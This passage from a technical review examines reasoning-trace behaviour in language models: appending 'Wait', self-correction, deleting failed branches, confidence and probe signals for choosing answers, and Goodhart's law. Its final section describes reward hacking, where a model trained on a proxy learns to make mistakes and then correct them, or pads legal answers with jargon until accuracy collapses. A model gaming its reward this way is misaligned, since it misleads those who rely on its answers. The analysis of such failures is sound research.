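The extra text might have helped even without the word, so the team also blocked the marker twice and inserted either a different word or nothing at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

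| When the model tries to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| It continues with no added word | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| It continues after "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| It continues after "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| It continues after "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Continuing without an added word lowered accuracy on two of the three sets, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. But the gain is tiny. Adding "Wait" twice yields one more correct answer on AIME and four more on the science questions than stopping does, and "Hmm" scores the same except for one fewer on AIME. The team ran the model at temperature 0, its most deterministic setting, so the table doesn't show how much these figures would vary between runs.

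Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1-32B's answers changed on only two AIME problems over the first four additions of "Wait". After the first addition it solved only one of them, and after the second only the other. Later swings in accuracy came from a single problem on which the model kept switching answers. Wu attributes most of the rise in s1's accuracy with trace length to the other half of the method, in which the researchers produced the shortest traces by interrupting the model.

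Wu also added "Wait" to the responses of four other models on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B kept its answer 98.9% of the time after the first addition, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. Qwen2.5-72B, a chat model, changed 30% of its answers after the first addition. After the second, its accuracy had risen from 15.6% to 18.9%, or three more right answers in 90 attempts. DeepSeek-V3 responded to the second "Wait" with a word-for-word copy of its previous response 86.7% of the time.

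Kang and colleagues found that models rarely correct their first candidate answer, which helps to explain these results. An appended "Wait" comes when the model is ready to stop, usually long after that first answer, so it adds more of the text that seldom changes the answer. The experiments don't test what would happen if a model revised more before its first answer, when more of the useful corrections may occur.

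### When additions start to hurt

Adding "Wait" enough times lowers accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest model was 82.2% accurate when it stopped by itself, after an average of 385 tokens. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, but further additions lowered it to 70.3% at about 16,000. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

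Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion. They propose that extra thinking only makes the model's answers more varied, and that variety helps up to a point. In their simplified model, answers lie on a line and follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the best answer. The expected reward is then

exp(−d² / 2V) / √(2πV), with V = σ_a² + σ_r²,

where d is the distance from the model's average answer to the best one, σ_a is the spread of the answers and σ_r is the width of the reward curve. This expression is largest when V = d². If the average answer is far from the best one, a wider spread at first puts more answers near the target and then scatters them too thinly. If the average answer is already close (d smaller than σ_r), any additional spread lowers the reward.

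Random variation is unlikely to explain the size of the early gain, however. Going from 82.2% to 87.3% means that at least 29% of the wrong answers became right, even if no right answer was lost. Answers to word problems must be exactly right, and randomly changing a wrong number will rarely produce the correct one. The additional text must have contained some useful work or given the model another chance to finish.

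The supporting measurements are also hard to interpret. The team reports that the entropy of the smallest model's final answers on MATH-500 rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as it added "Wait", while accuracy ended at 78.3%. At that accuracy, an average entropy of 3.0 would require over a thousand different wrong answers per problem, so the measure probably also counts differences in wording.

A practical objection to long chains of "Wait" is that the same tokens could be used for new attempts. At 385 tokens each, about 40 independent attempts at a GSM8K problem fit in 16,000 tokens. Taking the most common answer among independent attempts raised the smallest model's accuracy 10.1 points above that of a single attempt, whereas using the 16,000 tokens on "Wait" lowered it by 11.8. However, "Wait" was close to its worst at that length. It was still helping at 1,100 tokens, which is enough for fewer than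 three new attempts.

Recent training methods may leave even less to gain from extending a trace. *Budget Internalization* (2026) applied the same method to a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, discarding the model's final answer, reopening the trace and appending "Wait". The model used more tokens, but this did not restore the usual rise in accuracy with length.

### Correcting errors in its own text

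A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because nothing prompts it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears as the start of the model's own reply. The blind spot is

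1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but only 20% of the time when the model made it, its blind spot is 75%.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training or with their reasoning mode off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Appending "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 90.8% on the same tests. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with the mode on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own text.

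These effects are far larger than those on s1-32B, partly because most of the tested models had seen few corrections in training and so had more room to improve. The design also favours adding "Wait", because every test case contains an error and the word therefore can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. A model that changed its answer every time it saw "Wait" would score higher than one that judged each case carefully. Adding the word after correct answers would show how often it leads models to replace them with wrong ones.

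Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If "Wait" only removes the blind spot, most of a model's own errors will remain.

### A second pass with a cue

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that spontaneous changes of approach rarely helped their small models, then tried triggering one. After a normal response, they queried the model again with the same settings and appended "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The table compares the two passes for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The percentages in its last two columns are shares of the answers that were wrong or right the first time.

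| Task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 50,574 (23%) | 23,500 (23%) |
| Cryptic crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 5,380 (7%) | 5,004 (62%) |
| Rush Hour | 0.02% | 0.04% | 100 (0.03%) | 58 (78%) |

In mathematics, the second pass turned nearly a quarter of the right answers wrong, so it was not simply a careful check. Accuracy still rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. With answers changing at the same rates, a model that started with two-thirds of its answers right would have lost accuracy.

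A second attempt without the cue might do as well, depending on the kind of attempt. A completely new attempt at the same prompt has the same expected accuracy as the first, so gains and losses would roughly cancel. The crossword results were close to this. In mathematics, gains outnumbered losses by more than two to one, which is too large a difference for completely new attempts to explain.

But the second pass adds more than the word "wait". Its cue also tells the model to think step by step, which can improve answers by itself. If the model can build on its first response, it also gets more room to work. This could matter a great deal because the mathematics prompt caps the output at 750 tokens, and a second pass could finish what the first left out. A fair control would give the model the same material and the same number of tokens, with a neutral instruction such as "Continue". The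 main results compare the second pass only with the first, so the 8.4 points measure the effect of the whole procedure.

The same caution applies to the finding that the cue worked best when the model was uncertain. The gains were larger for the 20% of first responses with the highest entropy, but some of those responses were uncertain because the attempt happened to go badly, and a new attempt would tend to do better with or without a cue.

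### Suppressing and steering

Removing revisions is harder than adding them, because a model can revise its work in many ways. The most direct attempt is *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Chenlong Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to Feng and colleagues' summary of the paper, suppressing "wait" can shorten traces while preserving accuracy. This fits the evidence that models often write "wait" after an answer and then repeat the answer.

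Revision may still be useful even if average accuracy stays stable when a model can't write "wait". The model may write "hold on" instead, or change course without announcing it. Suppression could also leave some errors uncorrected while preventing an equal number of right answers from being changed to wrong ones. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, they removed every later revision, however the model worded it, and accuracy fell somewhat.

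Steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates text, without inserting or forbidding any words. Cheng and colleagues steered confidence, and Kim and colleagues steered surprise. Both interventions may have changed other things besides backtracking, so neither experiment isolates the effect of backtracking.

Tsui steered models with a more specific difference, between their activations when a planted error was in their own text and when the same error was in the user's. He averaged this difference over many examples and subtracted it from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which made them treat their own errors more like a user's. The models corrected more errors as he raised the strength of the steering from 1 to 3, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. He computed the average from grade-school mathematics, but it also worked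 on other sets of errors. But at a strength of 5, Llama's accuracy on the simplest questions fell from 48.6% to 27.3%.

Appending "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, although it greatly increased corrections in both models. The word therefore seems to trigger correction by another route. Tsui suggests the models learned this route from pretraining text in which such words precede a re-evaluation. The steering experiment, like his test of "Wait", used only responses with errors, so it doesn't measure how often steering makes a model change something that was right.

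### Deleting failed branches

Feng and colleagues edited wrong traces on HARP mathematics problems, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. They had Claude mark where a failed branch began. They then cut each trace off at the end of the branch and made three versions: one with the branch left in, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times with no token limit. They did this for both the first and the last failed branch. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

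| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Deleting the failed branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases what the model does next, even after the model has backtracked. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's last branch with a summary preserved 92% of the gain, so the harm doesn't seem to come from the information that an approach failed. The first branch of gpt-oss-120b is an exception. Summarizing it was only 1.5 points better than keeping it, while deleting it was 8.4 points better, so even a brief mention of the failed approach may have influenced the model.

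All 240 traces had ended in wrong answers, and this selection could produce the same pattern even if failed branches did no harm on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success before it tries an approach that fails, and the failed attempt raises that chance to 80% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. The average is still 50%, but most traces that end in wrong answers are ones where the failed attempt lowered the chance of success.

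| | All traces | Traces that ended wrong | Traces that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in which the branch confused the model | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Success when continuing with the branch | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Success when continuing without it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Apparent effect of deletion | 0 points | +18 points | −18 points |

If a researcher edited only the wrong traces, deletion would add 18 points, more than any gain Feng and colleagues measured. Replacing a confusing branch with a summary doesn't rule out this selection effect, because it also removes most of the confusion. Selection should matter more for the last branch, since the text just before the end is a better predictor of how the trace will turn out. Deletion did help more there for both models, but that result would also fit real harm that builds up over several failed attempts.

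Deleting failed branches from correct traces as well would help decide between these explanations. If deletion raised the success rate of correct traces or left it unchanged, failed branches would be harmful on average. If deletion lowered that rate enough to cancel the gains on wrong traces, the branches would be harmless on average, and some would be useful because they rule out a bad approach. The answer also matters in practice, because a user who wants to delete failed branches doesn't know which traces will end in a wrong answer.

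*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on that practical problem. In their system, a model writes one step at a time. If a check judges the answer wrong, the model points to the first mistaken step, and the system deletes everything from there on and lets the model try again. They tested eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of questions.

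The method improved accuracy by 20% to 40% when an answer key decided which answers needed revision. New attempts succeeded two to four times as often when the deletion removed the first real mistake as when it didn't. This supports the idea that leaving a mistake in the text makes a new attempt more likely to fail, although part of the difference may arise because mistakes are easier to locate on easier problems.

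Almost any form of retrying appears effective when an answer key is used, because only wrong answers are retried. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each attempt would reach 75% accuracy after retrying its wrong answers once, without locating any errors. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may come from this kind of resampling.

When the models had to judge their own answers, revision made 10.9% of the right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that starts at 60% accuracy loses 6.5 points and gains 2.5, and any model that starts above about 36% becomes less accurate. Requiring nine unanimous judgments before revising lowered the share of right answers made wrong to 6.0%, but also lowered the share of wrong answers corrected to 3.5%.

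Most of the damage came from runs that used up all their attempts without an approved answer. These runs turned 77.4% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 5.4% of the wrong ones. In runs that ended with the model approving its answer, the figures were 2.5% and 6.4%. The team then changed the system to return the original answer whenever a run ended without approval, after which the overall effect became positive.

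## Choosing and rejecting answers by trace features

A feature of a trace can help identify correct answers even if it doesn't affect whether they are correct. If traces with many abandoned branches are usually wrong, a developer who has sampled 64 answers can choose one from a trace with few. A user can reject answers from traces with many, and a program can stop a trace once it has too many. But the feature has to predict correctness better than signals that are easier to compute, such as the trace's length, the probabilities of its tokens and the number of other traces with the same answer.

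### Picking one trace out of 64

Feng and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and each question in GPQA Diamond, then took the answer from the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME this beat a random pick by about 5 to 13%, depending on the model, and on GPQA Diamond it helped every model. Picking by length or by the amount of review also helped most models, but less.

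If the AIME gains are percentage points, they amount to about two to four more problems solved out of 30. The error bars come from resampling the 64 traces for each problem, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a different set of 30 problems.

The team calls this test causal because it intervenes on the rule for choosing an answer. But the rule doesn't change the traces, so any feature that predicts correctness would pass, even if it is only a symptom of an earlier mistake. Only the team's other experiment, which deleted failed branches, provides evidence about causation.

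Even a weak predictor can produce a gain of this size. Suppose half of a model's traces on a question are right, and the scores for right and wrong traces follow two bell curves that overlap enough to give an AUROC of only 0.60. The top-scoring trace out of 64 would then be right about 70% of the time, because the highest scores come disproportionately from right traces. The failed-step fraction can't reach such extremes, since it can't fall below zero and several traces may tie there, but the same principle applies.

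The test also omits majority voting, the obvious alternative for anyone who already has 64 answers. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that voting over 512 traces raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 71.7% to 80.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 91.8% to 97.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Those gains are in the same range as the gains in the test, though they took more traces. Voting requires only the final answers, whereas calculating the failed-step fraction requires another model to convert every trace into a graph.

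### Word limits and the burst rule

The simplest way to reject doubtful traces is to discard the long ones. Rezazadeh and Davoodi applied a 12,000-word limit to Qwen3-8B, which raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.6% on AIME 2024 and from 64.5% to 71.7% on AIME 2025 but discarded 29.9% and 38.7% of the traces, respectively. A 10,000-word limit raised accuracy more on AIME 2024 (to 82.9%) but less on AIME 2025 (to 68.0%).

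A limit on finished traces can't react to what happens inside them, so the two researchers also built a rule that acts while the model is still writing. At a fixed checkpoint, a statistical model estimates the chance that the trace will end in a wrong answer. It uses six features of the text so far:

- moderate backtracks per 1,000 words
- the share of them that lie in bursts
- the average number of backtracks per burst
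- the size of the largest burst
- the position of the first strong backtrack
- the position of the first burst

The rule drops the trace if the estimate is above a cut-off. At 2,000 words, the trace must also contain at least two moderate backtracks to be dropped, so that a single early correction can't end it. Rezazadeh and Davoodi fitted the statistical model and the cut-off on other problems, then replayed the rule on finished traces. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining traces.

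| Words | Hard limit, 2024 | Burst rule, 2024 | Dropped by rule, 2024 | Hard limit, 2025 | Burst rule, 2025 | Dropped by rule, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 73.5% | 21.7% | 6.7% | 64.5% | 27.0% |
| 5,000 | 45.7% | 68.2% | 64.6% | 35.9% | 60.2% | 49.1% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 73.9% | 42.7% | 54.4% | 64.1% | 45.2% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 79.4% | 26.8% | 71.7% | 69.3% | 35.0% |

The rule's large advantage over hard limits of 2,000 to 8,000 words, which the paper emphasizes, makes the rule look better than it is. The scores are averages over problems, and a problem with no surviving trace seems to count as wrong. A limit of 2,000 words keeps only about a dozen of the 6,000 traces, so nearly every problem scores zero. The hard limits therefore score low because most problems go unanswered rather than because short traces are inaccurate.

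Random deletion is a fairer comparison. Discarding a quarter of the traces at random would leave accuracy at about 73.2% and 64.5%, and the burst rule at 2,000 words leaves it at 73.5% and 64.5%. The rule does worse than random deletion at 5,000 words and about the same at 8,000. It clearly helps only at 12,000 words, where a plain word limit helps slightly more. A version using only the number of moderate backtracks per 1,000 words was more accurate than the burst rule at 5,000 and 8,000 words and about the same at the other two checkpoints, so burst information added nothing useful here.

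A word limit that helps one model can hurt another. Qwen3.5-9B solved 93.3% of its AIME 2024 attempts, and its correct traces had a median length of 9,432 words. The 12,000-word limit, which had helped Qwen3-8B, lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score to 80.0%.

### Confidence from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities provide a measure of confidence that doesn't depend on which words it uses to express doubt. Fu and colleagues define confidence at one position as

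C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. If k is 2 and the two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, C is 0.69. If they have 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.31. The value rises when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms.

Averaging C over a whole trace can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so Fu and colleagues also average it over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. They score a trace by the windows with the lowest averages, or by the average over its last 2,048 tokens, which they call tail confidence. Sharp drops in confidence often come with repeated words such as "wait" and "however", so these scores partly overlap with a count of reflection tokens.

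The team drew 512 traces per question, kept the 10% with the highest tail confidence, and chose the answer by a vote among them, weighted by confidence. The table shows results on AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME: one trace | AIME: plain vote | AIME: confident tenth | HMMT: one trace | HMMT: plain vote | HMMT: confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
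| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

This filter beat a plain vote in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and question set and lost in the other 3. The average gain was 2.3 points, and nearly half of the total gain came from one model on HMMT. Weighting votes by average confidence without discarding any traces changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Filtering on confidence can lower accuracy when a model is confident in a wrong answer, because the remaining traces then give that same answer.

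The same measure can stop traces early. The model first writes 16 complete traces on the question, which set a threshold. It then abandons any later trace once the average confidence in the trace's current window falls below that threshold, and it stops sampling once the answers largely agree. Fu and colleagues report up to 84.7% fewer tokens than a full vote, with accuracy as high or higher. Some of that reduction comes from stopping when answers agree, which an ordinary vote could also do. Because the threshold comes from the same model and question, this method avoids the problem of applying one model's word limit to another.

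### How confidence changes over a trace

Two papers from May 2026 use both the size and the order of rises and falls in confidence. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, summarized each trace by its average uncertainty early, midway and late, the slope of the trend, and how closely it followed a straight line. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that reached correct answers. On GSM8K, classifiers trained on these features reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81 for five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, AUROCs ranged from near chance to about 0.80.

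The first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K, but this may not be a very early warning because solutions to these problems are short. Ghosal and colleagues measured an average of 385 tokens for a small distilled model on the same set. Each model also wrote only one trace per question, so early uncertainty may show that the question is hard rather than that the attempt is going badly.

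In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network on the confidence curve alone, without the question or the text. The network separated right from wrong traces best when it saw the end of the curve. Using its scores to weight votes among 128 traces raised accuracy over a plain vote by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 0.3 on MATH and 0.7 on MMLU. Each test set had 300 questions, so the largest gain was about two questions.

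Liu and colleagues also kept only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.7% to 74.7%. They point out that this left about 13 votes from 128 traces, compared with 51 in the earlier experiments.

### Probes that score candidate answers

A reasoning model's internal activations may contain more information about whether an answer is right than its output probabilities do. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the candidate answer in each piece as right or wrong. They then trained probes to predict that label from the reasoning model's activations at the end of each piece.

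They report AUROCs above 0.7 for every model and question set, but one of their results is 0.67. The best was above 0.9. The probes worked less well on question sets they weren't trained on. For an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.83 on GSM8K, but 0.63 on logic questions. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error was 0.28, so a fixed confidence threshold would be unreliable.

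Within one kind of question, the probe was a good guide to when to stop. Zhang and colleagues ended the same Llama model's MATH traces at the first candidate answer that the probe scored above 0.85. This used 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of candidate answers was about 5 points less accurate than stopping by the probe at similar token use. Kang and colleagues found that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, though on a different mix of problems.

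The probe stops a trace once its answer looks good, so it can shorten a single trace, for example by cutting the rechecks that a model often writes after it has the right answer. The burst rule instead stops a trace that looks bad, which helps only if other traces are available.

### Comparing the signals on one scale

*U-Space* compares many of these signals on the same responses, which three models of roughly 24 to 31 billion parameters gave to four question sets covering mathematics, exam subjects and trivia. It computes each AUROC twice, once over all responses and once within groups of similar length. The table shows averages over models and question sets. The probe follows the design of Zhang and colleagues.

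| Signal | AUROC, all responses | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token confidence | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Probe, tested on its training benchmark | 0.795 | 0.753 |
| Probe, tested on other benchmarks | 0.630 | 0.603 |

Length predicts correct answers as well as token confidence does, except among responses of similar length, where it is nearly useless by construction. Token confidence does only slightly worse among those responses, so most of what it captures is not length. The probe is the best signal on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it does worse than every other signal in the table except length among responses of similar length. All these figures pool different questions, so each partly reflects question difficulty. The comparison also uses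 confidence averaged over the whole response instead of the tail.

Rejecting answers by a score with an AUROC near 0.7 improves accuracy modestly. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow bell curves that give an AUROC of 0.7. Rejecting the most doubtful fifth of answers raises accuracy on the rest to about 85%, but roughly three in five of the rejected answers were right.

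The paper, from October 2026, also includes an experiment that changes the length of the reasoning trace without changing the answer. The researchers had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, with no reasoning. They then filled the reasoning section with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked that the model would still give the same answer, so any change in a score came from the padding.

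Scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose as the padding grew. Averages of entropy or token confidence instead indicated less uncertainty, because counting is highly predictable. If 1,000 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 3,000 predictable tokens with an average of 0.02, the average falls to 0.14 even though the answer is no better. Counting is artificial filler, but a model that repeatedly restates a settled answer also produces predictable text. Measures taken at a single point, such as the end of the reasoning, changed much less.

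### What wording adds

Some results suggest that a trace's wording helps predict correctness even after accounting for length. Hassid and colleagues mostly found fewer backtracks in correct traces than in incorrect ones of similar length, and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues predicted correctness better from length and the kinds of steps in a trace than from length alone. But Althoubi's count of hedges predicted correctness no better than chance after controlling for length. None of the three tests controlled for token confidence.

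Counts of reflection tokens probably add less to a prediction of correctness when token probabilities are also known. Reflection tokens tend to appear where confidence drops, and Cheng and colleagues made models write more of them by lowering internal confidence. A count of "wait" may therefore mostly be a rough measure of confidence, which token probabilities measure directly.

But average confidence misses some information about doubt. *U-Space* multiplies average entropy by a second score, which measures how strongly the model's activations at the end of the reasoning align with words for doubt rather than certainty. Among responses of similar length, this raised the AUROC from 0.659 to 0.692. When the researchers decoded those activations, the doubt words almost never ranked among the most likely words, so this is evidence about internal doubt, not about what the model writes.

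Of the written features, the failed-step fraction is the most likely to improve predictions based on length and token confidence, because it depends on which attempts the model dropped rather than how hesitant the text sounds. Feng and colleagues compared it with length, review and random choice, but not with token confidence. Their 64 traces per question would suit a direct test of whether a statistical model that predicts correctness from length and confidence improves when the failed-step fraction is added.

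### Reading a single trace

A person with one trace can't rank it against 63 others, and finding a backtrack in it changes the odds of a correct answer very little. Qwen3-8B was right in 73.2% of its AIME 2024 traces. The rates that Rezazadeh and Davoodi report imply that it was right in about 72% of traces with at least one moderate backtrack and 68 to 69% of traces with a strong one. The absence of a strong backtrack is more informative. About 97 to 98% of traces without one were right, but only about one trace in six fell into this group, and many of those probably came from easier problems.

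Whether self-correction predicts a right or wrong answer may depend on the model. Changes of approach were associated with wrong answers in the small models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained on mathematics, but revisions were associated with right answers in the reasoning models that Nyandwi and colleagues tested. Without knowing how a particular model usually behaves, a reader has no good reason to trust an answer more or less because its trace contains the word "wait".

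The reasoning after a backtrack is a better guide to whether the answer is correct than the backtrack itself. A reader can check whether the model's objection to its earlier step is correct, whether the new step resolves it, and whether later steps use the corrected result. An answer is more suspect when the model is still retracting steps in the last lines of the trace than when it corrected itself early and retracted nothing afterwards.

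Readers who can't judge the steps can run the question again and compare answers. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, taking the most common answer beat using a single trace by 3 to 15 points for every model on every question set, though this took 512 traces per question.

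## The argument that training on a signal destroys it

Backtracks, hedges and abandoned branches mostly arose as by-products of training models to reach right answers, or to imitate models trained that way. A developer who learned that one of these features predicts correctness might start to reward it. A common argument holds that the feature would then stop predicting anything:

1. The feature predicts correctness only because of how traces now arise.
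2. Training rewards the feature itself.
3. The model can produce the feature without being right more often.
4. The feature will therefore appear in right and wrong traces alike.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the feature appears in 60% of correct traces and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 traces, 300 correct and 150 wrong traces have the feature, so a trace with it is correct 67% of the time. If training puts the feature in 95% of both groups without changing the model's accuracy, 475 correct and 475 wrong traces have it. A trace with the feature is then correct 50% of the time, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so seeing the feature no longer helps a reader predict whether the answer is correct.

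This is an application of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. Here the goal is a correct answer and the proxy is the feature.

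### Testing the premises

Goodhart's law concerns genuine patterns, not flukes. Steele explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that such patterns depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data was collected. For reasoning traces, the training method takes the place of those institutions, which may be why revision correlated with correct answers in some models and wrong answers in others.

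But a feature might help cause correct answers, as Feng and colleagues argue that avoiding failed branches does. Training on it would then improve the model. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming that the feature causes the whole 30-point lift in the example and that training puts it in 95% of traces.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with the feature | Accuracy without it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
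| Before training | 50% | 67% | 36% | 0.65 |
| After training, if the feature has no effect on answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| After training, if the feature causes correct answers | 65% | 67% | 36% | 0.53 |

In the causal case, accuracy rises by 15 points and the lift stays the same, but the AUROC still drops to 0.53 because nearly every trace now has the feature. Training on a feature can therefore improve accuracy while removing most of the feature's value for choosing answers.

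The argument assumes that training rewards self-correction and backtracking, but much reasoning training does not. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, did not depend on the content of its reasoning. This weakens the argument less than it seems to, because training can make these behaviors more common without rewarding them directly if they tend to accompany something it does reward.

The premise that a model can produce the feature without being right more often is the hardest to judge in general, because rewarding good form might teach good reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) scores the structure of a model's argument, and adding this score to rewards for correctness and length raised accuracy further on grade-school mathematics and on science questions. That is evidence against the premise for this score. It doesn't establish whether the score still separates right traces from wrong ones after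 training, since a model can improve while its right and wrong traces come to look the same.

Even if all three premises hold, the feature may not become equally common in right and wrong traces, because training might stop early or a penalty for drifting from the original model might limit the feature's spread. If half of all traces were right, and the feature appeared in 95% of right traces and 80% of wrong ones, a trace with it would be right 54% of the time and a trace without it only 20%. A reader would then learn more from its absence than from its presence. But GRPO keeps favouring the feature as long as some traces on a question have it and others don't, so with enough training it tends to spread to all of them.

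### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which can occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing high scores also favours measurement errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A developer who picks the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction from a set of 64 will sometimes get one in which the labeller overlooked a failed branch. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, a trace that scores 4 points above average will on average be only 2 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but a trace chosen this way is still better on average than a random one.

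In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy beyond the range where the correlation was observed. For example, among traces thousands of tokens long, the shorter ones are more often right, but a strong reward for brevity could push a model to answer immediately and skip steps that the problem needs. Su and colleagues saw a mild version of this even without such a reward, when they found that the shortest of ten traces was often not the most accurate.

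Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher raises students' grades by altering the records. Deleting every "maybe" from a model's traces would likewise leave the errors in place. The same thing can happen when the proxy and the goal share a cause. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting for length produces longer answers of the same quality.

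In adversarial Goodhart, a second party responds to the measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Rewarding a model for correcting mistakes can likewise lead it to make mistakes and then correct them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward.

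These effects also differ in how much damage they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when further optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. It proves that which case occurs depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from traces that the measure badly overrates, so optimizing for high scores does harm.

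The worked example is a weak case because accuracy stays at 50%. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) report a strong one in *Better Call Reward*, where rewarding a model for citations, legal jargon and length cut its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions from 50% to 7%. Most of its responses filled the 256-token limit without reaching an answer. The team had designed a score of how lawyerly the text looked as a warning sign, but the scores clustered near the maximum and no longer carried information about correctness. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured, so it was bound to fail along with the reward.

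### How easily a model can fake each feature

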